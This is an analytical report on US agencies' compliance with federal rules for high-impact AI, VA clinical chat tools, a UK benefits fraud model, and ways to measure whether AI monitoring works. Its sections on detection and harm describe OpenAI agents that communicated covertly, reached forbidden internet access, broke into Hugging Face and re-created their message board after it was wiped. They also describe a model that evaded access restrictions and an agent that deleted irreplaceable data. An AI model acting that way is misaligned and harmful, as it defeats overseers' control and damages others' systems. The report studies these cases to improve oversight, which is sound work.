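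An agency must stop using a high-impact system if the system doesn't comply with the minimum practices, which agencies had to document by 3 April 2026, or if the agency can't properly reduce the risks. If a system merely performs below "an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it is fixed. Only the rule on minimum practices came with a date, and compliance with it depends on safeguards and documents rather than results. An agency could therefore keep using an assistant that gets 8% of its drafts wrong if the documentation is complete, but would have to stop using a more accurate one that has no impact assessment.

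A small, short pilot is exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer has certified it, though the agency should still follow them where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

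An agency with an unfinished safeguard in late March 2026 could finish it, switch off the AI system, run the system as a pilot, get a waiver, or decide that the system wasn't high-impact after all.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies used nearly all of these options. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories, the public lists of AI uses that most agencies must update at least once a year. These are the main results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

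| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | One high-impact use. It said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring protocols still in progress and no completed independent review |
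| State | Retired one high-impact use. The other two had no information on appeals |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet all the requirements. It reclassified another |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory |

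The deadline had some effect, since VA, Labor and State all reported withdrawing systems. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished. Under M-25-21, NASA should have stopped using the system unless an exception applied.

The Energy Department's two uses were Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Reclassifying them may have been correct, because people use general office assistants mostly for emails and summaries. But the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and the same kind of tool can affect someone's health if a doctor uses it to write medical notes.

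Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one of the few, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The department didn't class the tool as high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

### What has happened since

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, published its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. It had over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had now filled in most of the safeguard fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found less reassuring changes:

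- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool that checks travellers' identities. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously published.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", although the tool had been operating since September 2025. It deleted those safeguard fields too, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The tool had been in use for a year before the inventory showed it.
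- ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which had rated people's risk of absconding since 2019.

DHS upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact and gave a reason for one of its downgrades. It also retired a doubtful risk score, which may be what the rules were meant to achieve. But it didn't explain the retirement, so outsiders can't tell whether monitoring had found a fault.

DHS also classes some tools as not high-impact on the grounds that people review their output. One is ELITE, which extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records to help officers find people. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. The memorandum partly supports her, because under it human oversight alone doesn't settle the classification. DHS can reply that an address is only a lead and the officer decides what to do with it.

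The department could help settle whether officers are making real decisions by publishing how often they reject a lead. A 30% rejection rate would mean they probably are, but a 1% rate could mean either that the tool is very accurate or that officers rely on it almost completely. Someone would have to check a sample of leads to find out which.

A revised DHS directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) object that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's stricter conditions should still apply to waivers of the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

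The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general, a legally independent internal watchdog, then found a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes loans and fraud detection. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

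Hiring may be the next area where agencies apply the high-impact label less often. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. However, OMB's list includes pre-employment screening.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

VA had the most complete record in April, but its inspector general had already found a serious gap. VA lets its health staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. Clinicians can paste in details of a case, ask for a draft note, and copy the result into the patient's record. If the tool adds a false symptom or leaves out an allergy, the mistake can affect later treatment.

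In January 2026, the VA inspector general's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI chat tools. An informal collaboration between VA's chief AI officer and its National AI Institute, an office with three staff, was driving the work on AI in health care. They had introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

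The inspector general's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, June 2026), explains how errors could go unnoticed. VA had no way to measure how much clinicians used the tools, and nothing in a patient's record identified text that AI had written. Staff report medical errors and near misses to a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. Investigators searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

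The tools may have caused errors that this result doesn't reflect, because the reporting form had no category for AI. Suppose clinicians used the tools for 500,000 notes a year, and 1 in 2,000 led to a report. That would produce 250 reports, about one in every 720 reports filed, and staff might have put all of them under headings such as "medication" or "delayed diagnosis". The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but VA shares the system with the Defense Department, and nobody had made a formal decision.

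VA hadn't classed the chat tools as high-impact, so the minimum practices didn't apply to them. Its leaders compared them to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text. Staff had shared 135 prompts for the chat tools in an internal app, and 79 of them were clinical, including 56 for writing notes. VA did class another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. VA was therefore monitoring only one of the three tools that drafted medical notes.

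The inspector general's own staff used Copilot Chat to go through their evidence, and said this use wasn't high-impact because they didn't base decisions on it. That is reasonable, and it shows why agencies have to classify each use, not just each product.

The VA first responded publicly that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). This doesn't answer the watchdog's finding, because a doctor who reads a record six months later may not know that AI wrote part of it or left something out.

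The department's actions were more useful. It gave the patient safety centre a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and began work with the Defense Department on an AI category for error reports. It accepted two of the June recommendations and a third in principle, and set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the first warning. Clinicians can use the tools in the meantime.

A category on the form will help only when the person reporting knows that AI was involved, so VA also needs a label on AI-drafted text in the patient's record. Clinicians copy the text across by hand and may forget to label it. It would be safer to build drafting into the record software and have it label the text automatically.

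Some of the delay came from the rules. One VA leader said the guidance was to minimise bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 directs agencies both to remove unnecessary barriers and to manage risks proportionately, but VA's leaders acted on the first instruction much sooner than the second.

### A fraud model in Britain

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to pick out possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Staff then review those requests. In February 2024 the department compared how the model treated different groups and found that the model wrongly selected some people more often than others, depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. As with the lender's credit checks, only a comparison across many cases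 could reveal these differences.

The department argued, as DHS and VA have, that a person always makes the final decision. That may prevent some wrongful refusals, but people the model wrongly selects still face an investigation and perhaps a delay in getting money they need immediately. The analysis also left out several characteristics, including race and sex, so it couldn't rule out other disparities.

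The public learned of the results ten months later, in December 2024, when the *Guardian* reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom of information law. The department had carried out real monitoring, but outsiders couldn't see it. American inventories, by contrast, often report monitoring without giving any results.

### Do inventories show that monitoring takes place?

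The entry for ICE's Mobile Fortify app shows how little an inventory can reveal about monitoring. According to FedScoop, agents were already using the app on the street in January 2026 while ICE's monitoring protocols and impact assessment were still unfinished. By June the entry read: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes notes that the entry gives no results from those protocols and no performance rate. Readers cannot tell from it whether ICE built a thorough monitoring programme in those five months or wrote a short document.

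An agency's admission that something is missing is much better evidence than a "yes". NASA had no reason to describe its protocols as unfinished if they were complete, so readers can believe it. A "yes" is easy to write, and in April the alternative was to switch the system off.

Outside checks of the inventories have mostly tested whether the entries are complete. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the DHS inventory contained the required information, but didn't assess whether the systems gave accurate results. This was still progress from 2024, when GAO found that DHS didn't verify whether its entries were really AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries wasn't. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that in the 2024 inventory, DHS left three questions about harm, unequal effects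 and appeals unanswered in 90% of cases.

Agencies also leave some systems out of their public inventories. ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but only 23 appeared in the public inventory, according to records that Lawfare describes. An audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 uses that the department had listed internally but left out of the public inventory without formal justification. Some gaps are legitimate. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some ordinary commercial AI in bulk, and requires individual entries for any use they judge to be high-impact. This avoids pointless paperwork, but if an agency wrongly decides that a commercial chatbot isn't high-impact, the public may never see an entry for it.

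The inventories are still worth having. FedScoop noticed Energy's reclassifications and the deleted DHS fields only because both departments had published earlier versions to compare. But self-reported entries don't prove that anyone is monitoring a system. The strongest evidence about monitoring came from inspectors general, who interviewed staff, read internal documents and searched the error reports themselves. Those investigations are slow. The one at VA covered two tools and took about eight months from start to final report.

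OMB could check more systems with less work, because M-25-21 already requires agencies to be ready to document their safeguards on request. Each quarter, OMB could choose ten "yes" entries at random and request the latest monitoring results for each, including how many cases staff examined and how many were wrong. If one in five "yes" entries had no monitoring results to support it, a sample of ten would include at least one such entry 89% of the time.

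## How can one tell whether monitoring and adaptation work?

A "yes" about monitoring in an agency's inventory doesn't show whether the monitoring works, and there is no agreed way to find out. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in NIST's workshops complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". An organisation therefore has to choose its own measures.

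Monitoring normally leads to a lasting repair only if the system records the fault and people detect it, find its cause, and fix it. Each step can fail separately. The last column gives invented results for the benefits office. Each share counts only the faults for which the previous step succeeded.

| Link | Measures | Share of faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Share of activity recorded, and share of decisions an outsider can reconstruct | 95% |
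| Detection | Recall, precision and time to detect | 80% |
| Diagnosis | Share of faults traced to the right step | 70% |
| Response | Time to contain, and share fixed before a deadline | 90% |

With these results, the office fixes 48% of its faults (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90). Perfect records would raise that to only 50%, while improving diagnosis from 70% to 90% would raise it to 62%. An office that measured only its records wouldn't know that improving diagnosis would help more.

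### Can an outsider reconstruct a decision?

The simplest measure of the records is coverage, the share of actions that have a matching trace. If the office's nightly comparison matched 409 of 412 payments to traces, coverage would be 99.3%. The office should also calculate coverage separately for risky actions, because three unrecorded payment changes could matter more than a thousand unrecorded database searches.

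But a recorded decision may still lack the details an investigator needs. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a measure of this called reconstructability. It covers eight properties of a decision:

- what the agent did
- what permission it had
- what the monitor saw
- which policy was in force
- who was responsible
- whether someone could re-run the decision under different conditions
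- whether the evidence is enough to settle the particular claim someone is making about the decision
- whether the trace would reveal that the agent knew it was being tested

Each property has a fixed list of evidence. Its score is the share of that list that the trace contains and links to the decision. For permission, the list has four items: the action requested, the verdict, the rule applied, and the person on whose authority the agent acted. If the trace of claim 58213 has only the first two, permission scores 0.5.

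The overall score is the lowest score among the properties that matter for the claim. Suppose the claim is that a refusal followed the rules, and the trace scores 1 for the action, 0.5 for permission and 0 for the policy in force. The overall score is 0, rather than the average of 0.5, because nobody can check a refusal against an unknown policy.

Solozobov's released software is simpler. It makes twelve checks, gives each 1, 0.5 or 0, and takes the average. These are its results for four traces:

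| Trace | Score | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public session of a coding agent | 0.458 | Nothing identifies a scorer or monitor |
| Public session of a web-research agent | 0.458 | Incomplete messages and tool calls |
| Log from Inspect, a testing tool | 0.667 | No exact model version |
| Invented trace with unusually full records | 0.833 | Incomplete notes on policy and re-running |

None of the four met the conditions for re-running the decision with a change such as a different permission. Solozobov also scored two invented records of the same billing conversation, and the result rose from 0.542 to 0.667 when the record included the exact model version, the scorer, the monitor and its scores.

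Four traces are too few to show how good records usually are. Solozobov chose the lists of evidence and acknowledges that nobody has validated them. The average can also make a poor trace look better than it is, because two of the twelve checks don't depend on the trace. The operator supplies the answer to one, and the software writes the answer to the other. The coding session earned full marks on only three checks, including these two.

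The metric is most useful as a checklist. For a direct test, the office could have someone from another team reconstruct 20 randomly chosen refusals from the traces alone, then check the answers against the original systems.

### Recall, precision and time to detect

To measure recall, the office needs faults it already knows about. It can plant some among its normal cases, without telling the staff who read the alarms, and stop the resulting letters before they go out. If it plants 50 and the monitor flags 45, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

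The result also depends on how realistic the planted faults are. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested monitors on agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A monitor that compared the text of conversations scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer but only 0.55 when another model did. The office should therefore base its planted faults on real ones and have people outside the monitoring team write some of them.

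A monitor can achieve high recall just by flagging everything. One model judge in the same tests labeled 99% of the runs as failures. So the office also has to measure precision, which takes little extra work if staff record whether each alarm they read was real.

Time to detect sounds like a single number, but it depends on what counts as detection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after weeks of leaving messages for one another on an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

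| Date | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message | 0 |
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access | About 14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails | 54 |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual activity | 68 |
| 20 July | Investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face | 69 |

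OpenAI could say that it took either two weeks or ten to detect the problem. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were, so the earlier sighting had not led to an effective response. For most purposes, detection time should be measured up to the point when someone with the power to act understands what is happening.

An average time to detect leaves out every fault that nobody found. If an office plants ten faults, finds eight within two days and never finds the other two, its average is at most two days. Reporting that it found 80% of the faults within two days is more honest.

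### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Planted faults measure recall only for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. To estimate recall for real faults, the office can compare two independent ways of finding them. Suppose that in one month an extra round of grading finds 30 wrongful refusals, appeals find 20, and 12 people are on both lists. Grading found 12 of the 20 that appeals found, or 60%. If it found the same share of all wrongful refusals, its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50.

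In general, if two channels find *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems, with *m* in common,

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The two lists contain 38 different people, so about 12 wrongful refusals are missing from both. With counts this small, the true total could easily be 40 or 60.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other, so the estimate is too low if both channels find the same obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 faults, half obvious and half subtle, and each channel finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 45, and they share about 32. The formula then gives a total of about 62, which is about 38 too few. It also can't count any kind of fault that neither channel ever finds, such as wrongful refusals that look correct to graders and that claimants don't appeal.

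OpenAI's monitor for coding agents, for example, flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If the monitor raised 1,000 alerts and employees reported 20 problems, all of them among the 1,000, the formula gives a total of 1,000 × 20 / 20 = 1,000, which would mean the monitor missed nothing.

Twenty reports are too few to support that conclusion. If the monitor's recall is *R*, the chance that it catches all 20 is *R*²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 86% on recall. The bound would be 55% with five reports and 97% with 100. These bounds apply only to the kinds of problems employees notice, so catching all 20 is weak evidence that the monitor would catch well-hidden sabotage.

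A second channel is more informative if it relies on different evidence. Users' reactions, for example, can reveal problems that the users didn't recognise, as OpenAI found. The benefits office could look for claimants who phone twice about the same letter, then compare those cases with the ones its monitors flagged.

### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Once staff know that a case went wrong, they have to find the cause. Researchers have built benchmarks that test whether a model can find it from a trace.

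The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents working together. For each run, experts marked the agent responsible and the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. By this standard, the step to mark in claim 58213 is the fourth span, where the office's software passed on only the older of two records. The caseworker could also have prevented the refusal at the sixth span, but the benchmark counts only the earliest such step.

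*TRAIL* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, from agents that research questions or fix software. People marked 841 errors in the traces, and a model has to identify the span and type of each one.

*TRACE* (2026) cites the first Who&When scores, and Solozobov cites the best early score on TRAIL. Some of the best recent results come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026).

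| Task | Early score | Recent scores on the benchmark's two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When: name the agent | 53.5% | 74.1% and 66.7% |
| Who&When: name the exact step | 14.2% | 32.8% and 50.0% |
| TRAIL: name the span and type of error | 11% | 61.6% and 63.8% |

Diagnosis has clearly improved, but small differences between methods mean little. The first part of Who&When has only 58 runs, so the 3.45-percentage-point lead of Liao and colleagues' method on that part amounts to two runs. Results for the same method also vary between publications. A simple method that goes through the log step by step finds 6.9% of the faulty steps in this part in Liao and colleagues' comparison, but 24.1% in *DAAF* (2026).

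On TRAIL, the biggest gain came from changing how the model reads the trace. When GPT-5.4 read a whole trace at once, it identified both the span and type correctly for 14.6% of the errors it reported in the research traces and 1.4% in the longer software traces. Madvil and colleagues used the same model to judge each span separately and reached the scores in the table. They work for Deepchecks, which makes the evaluation framework they tested. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that removing irrelevant steps before diagnosis improved one method's accuracy by 8.1 points, to 50%.

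The TRAIL scores measure precision, not how many errors the model missed. *AgentCompass* (2025) counts 1,987 spans in the benchmark, 575 of them with at least one error, so a span picked at random would be faulty about 29% of the time. When GPT-5.4 read whole traces, it gave the correct location for 29% of the errors it reported in the research traces.

Naagarajan and Streif describe a similar problem with identifying the faulty step. In their customer-service tests, someone who read nothing and always named the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time in the groups where agents mostly gave up too early. In such cases no single step makes failure inevitable, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up. Re-running the tasks confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures.

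This shortcut works much less well on Who&When. Always naming the last step scores 12% on the first part, and always naming the first step scores 16% on the second, so the recent results on this benchmark reflect real skill. The benchmark's own best early score on the first part was 8.8%, below the shortcut's 12%.

A tool that works on one agent may fail on another. The tool in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the faulty step in 82% of runs on kinds of task that were not in its training data. On agent software that was not in its training data, it found the faulty step in 49.0% of runs, slightly less often than always naming the last step would (49.4%).

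The hardest of these tests may be the one in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). People marked the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps, and the best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task did better than all six. Stronger general models have come out since and may have narrowed the gap.

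Before buying a diagnosis tool, the benefits office should test it on past faults whose causes are already known, and compare its accuracy with that of a baseline that always names the same span. A tool that is right half the time can still save staff work if they check its answers, but letting software change the assistant based on those answers alone would be dangerous.

### Drills

A drill measures how quickly staff can contain a fault. The office could plant a harmless test claim that sets off a serious alarm, then record what happens:

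| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The alarm reaches the engineer on duty |
| 10:12 | She acknowledges it and asks a manager for permission to remove the assistant's access to payments |
| 10:50 | The manager agrees |
| 10:53 | The software removes the access |
| 11:05 | Staff confirm that the assistant has changed no payments since 10:53 |

The time to contain is 53 minutes, including 38 minutes spent waiting for the manager. A faster off switch would save three minutes at most. If the office's rules already let the engineer remove the access herself, the easiest improvement is to make sure everyone on duty knows that.

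The confirmation at 11:05 matters because a fix may not hold. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the server that its agents had used for messages. The rebuild wiped the messages, but the agents set up a new message board the same day. If staff had stopped timing the response when they finished the rebuild, they would have recorded a containment that lasted less than a day.

Some drills should take place at awkward times, such as late on a Friday, and some should include a rollback, because the provider may have withdrawn the old model. The office should also measure how long it takes to find and pay everyone affected. Drills probably make response times look better than they are, because planted alarms tend to have a clear cause, while real ones can leave staff arguing for hours about whether anything is wrong.

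### When a measure becomes a target

Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that two problems make it hard to choose measures, even in organisations with well-balanced incentives. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

Goodhart's law applies to all the measures above. If managers reward staff for closing alarms quickly, staff can close them unread. If managers reward high precision, engineers can set the monitor to flag only the most obvious cases. Solozobov's software can also calculate coverage, the share of risky steps that a monitor has scored. Coverage is just as easy to inflate, because a monitor that gave every step a score of zero would achieve 100%. Solozobov warns that this figure doesn't show whether the scores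 are right.

The office can make this harder by pairing measures so that improving one tends to worsen the other. It could report the time to close an alarm alongside the share of closed alarms on which a second reader disagrees, and precision alongside recall on planted faults. Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the planted faults and change them regularly, because engineers who know the test cases will eventually tune the monitor to them.

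The streetlight effect is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone cheating. The office's software automatically produces figures for uptime, response time and cost per case, so these fill the dashboard. None of them would change if the assistant wrongly refused 300 people a month. Counting wrong refusals takes hours of grading, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable right answers among the main barriers to monitoring. Before building a dashboard, the office should write down the harms it most wants to avoid and find a measure for each, leaving a visible blank for any harm without one.

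### Does monitoring reduce harm?

An office could do well on every measure above without helping claimants much, for example if the faults it fixes are trivial. To find out whether the monitoring helps, someone has to compare what happens to claimants with and without it.

OpenAI has published the closest thing to such a comparison. In 2026 the company paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after the model got around restrictions on what it could reach. Engineers added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), they then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. After several weeks of renewed use, the company had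 seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is useful evidence that the monitor catches more of the failures that prompted it, but weak evidence about harm. OpenAI gives no figures and graded the severity itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out. The model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour when engineers recreate a situation, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI had also retrained the model and given users more control, so it is hard to tell how much the monitor contributed to the quiet weeks that followed.

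The quiet weeks are also evidence only about the places OpenAI was monitoring. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked the company's own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Those agents had been running in security tests with fewer safeguards.

Rahman and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, but not in a deployed system. They had agents attempt each task several times and used their small model to choose the best attempt. The success rate rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks, and by two or three percentage points on two others. A higher success rate doesn't establish that agents do less harm, because some of the runs they studied passed the tasks' tests while doing damage. In one, the agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space.

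No published study appears to compare how much harm similar deployed AI systems do to people with and without monitoring. Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for guidance on field studies. One workshop participant said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

A simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. Offices tend to add monitoring after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably be better anyway. Better monitoring can also raise the number of known faults while the real number falls.

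A better study would use 20 benefits offices with the same assistant. Ten offices, chosen at random, could get the new monitoring six months before the others. Graders who don't know which group a case comes from would check a random sample of decisions a month after they were made and count those that are still wrong.

Suppose monitoring reduces that share from 4% to 3%. With 1,000 graded decisions from each office, the study could measure the difference to within about half a percentage point, or somewhat less precisely if the offices differ a lot. With only one office in each group, the margin would be 1.6 points, too wide to detect the improvement. Even the larger study would reveal almost nothing about harms that occur once in 10,000 cases, so for those, organisations will have to rely on planted faults, drills and careful investigation of the incidents they find.
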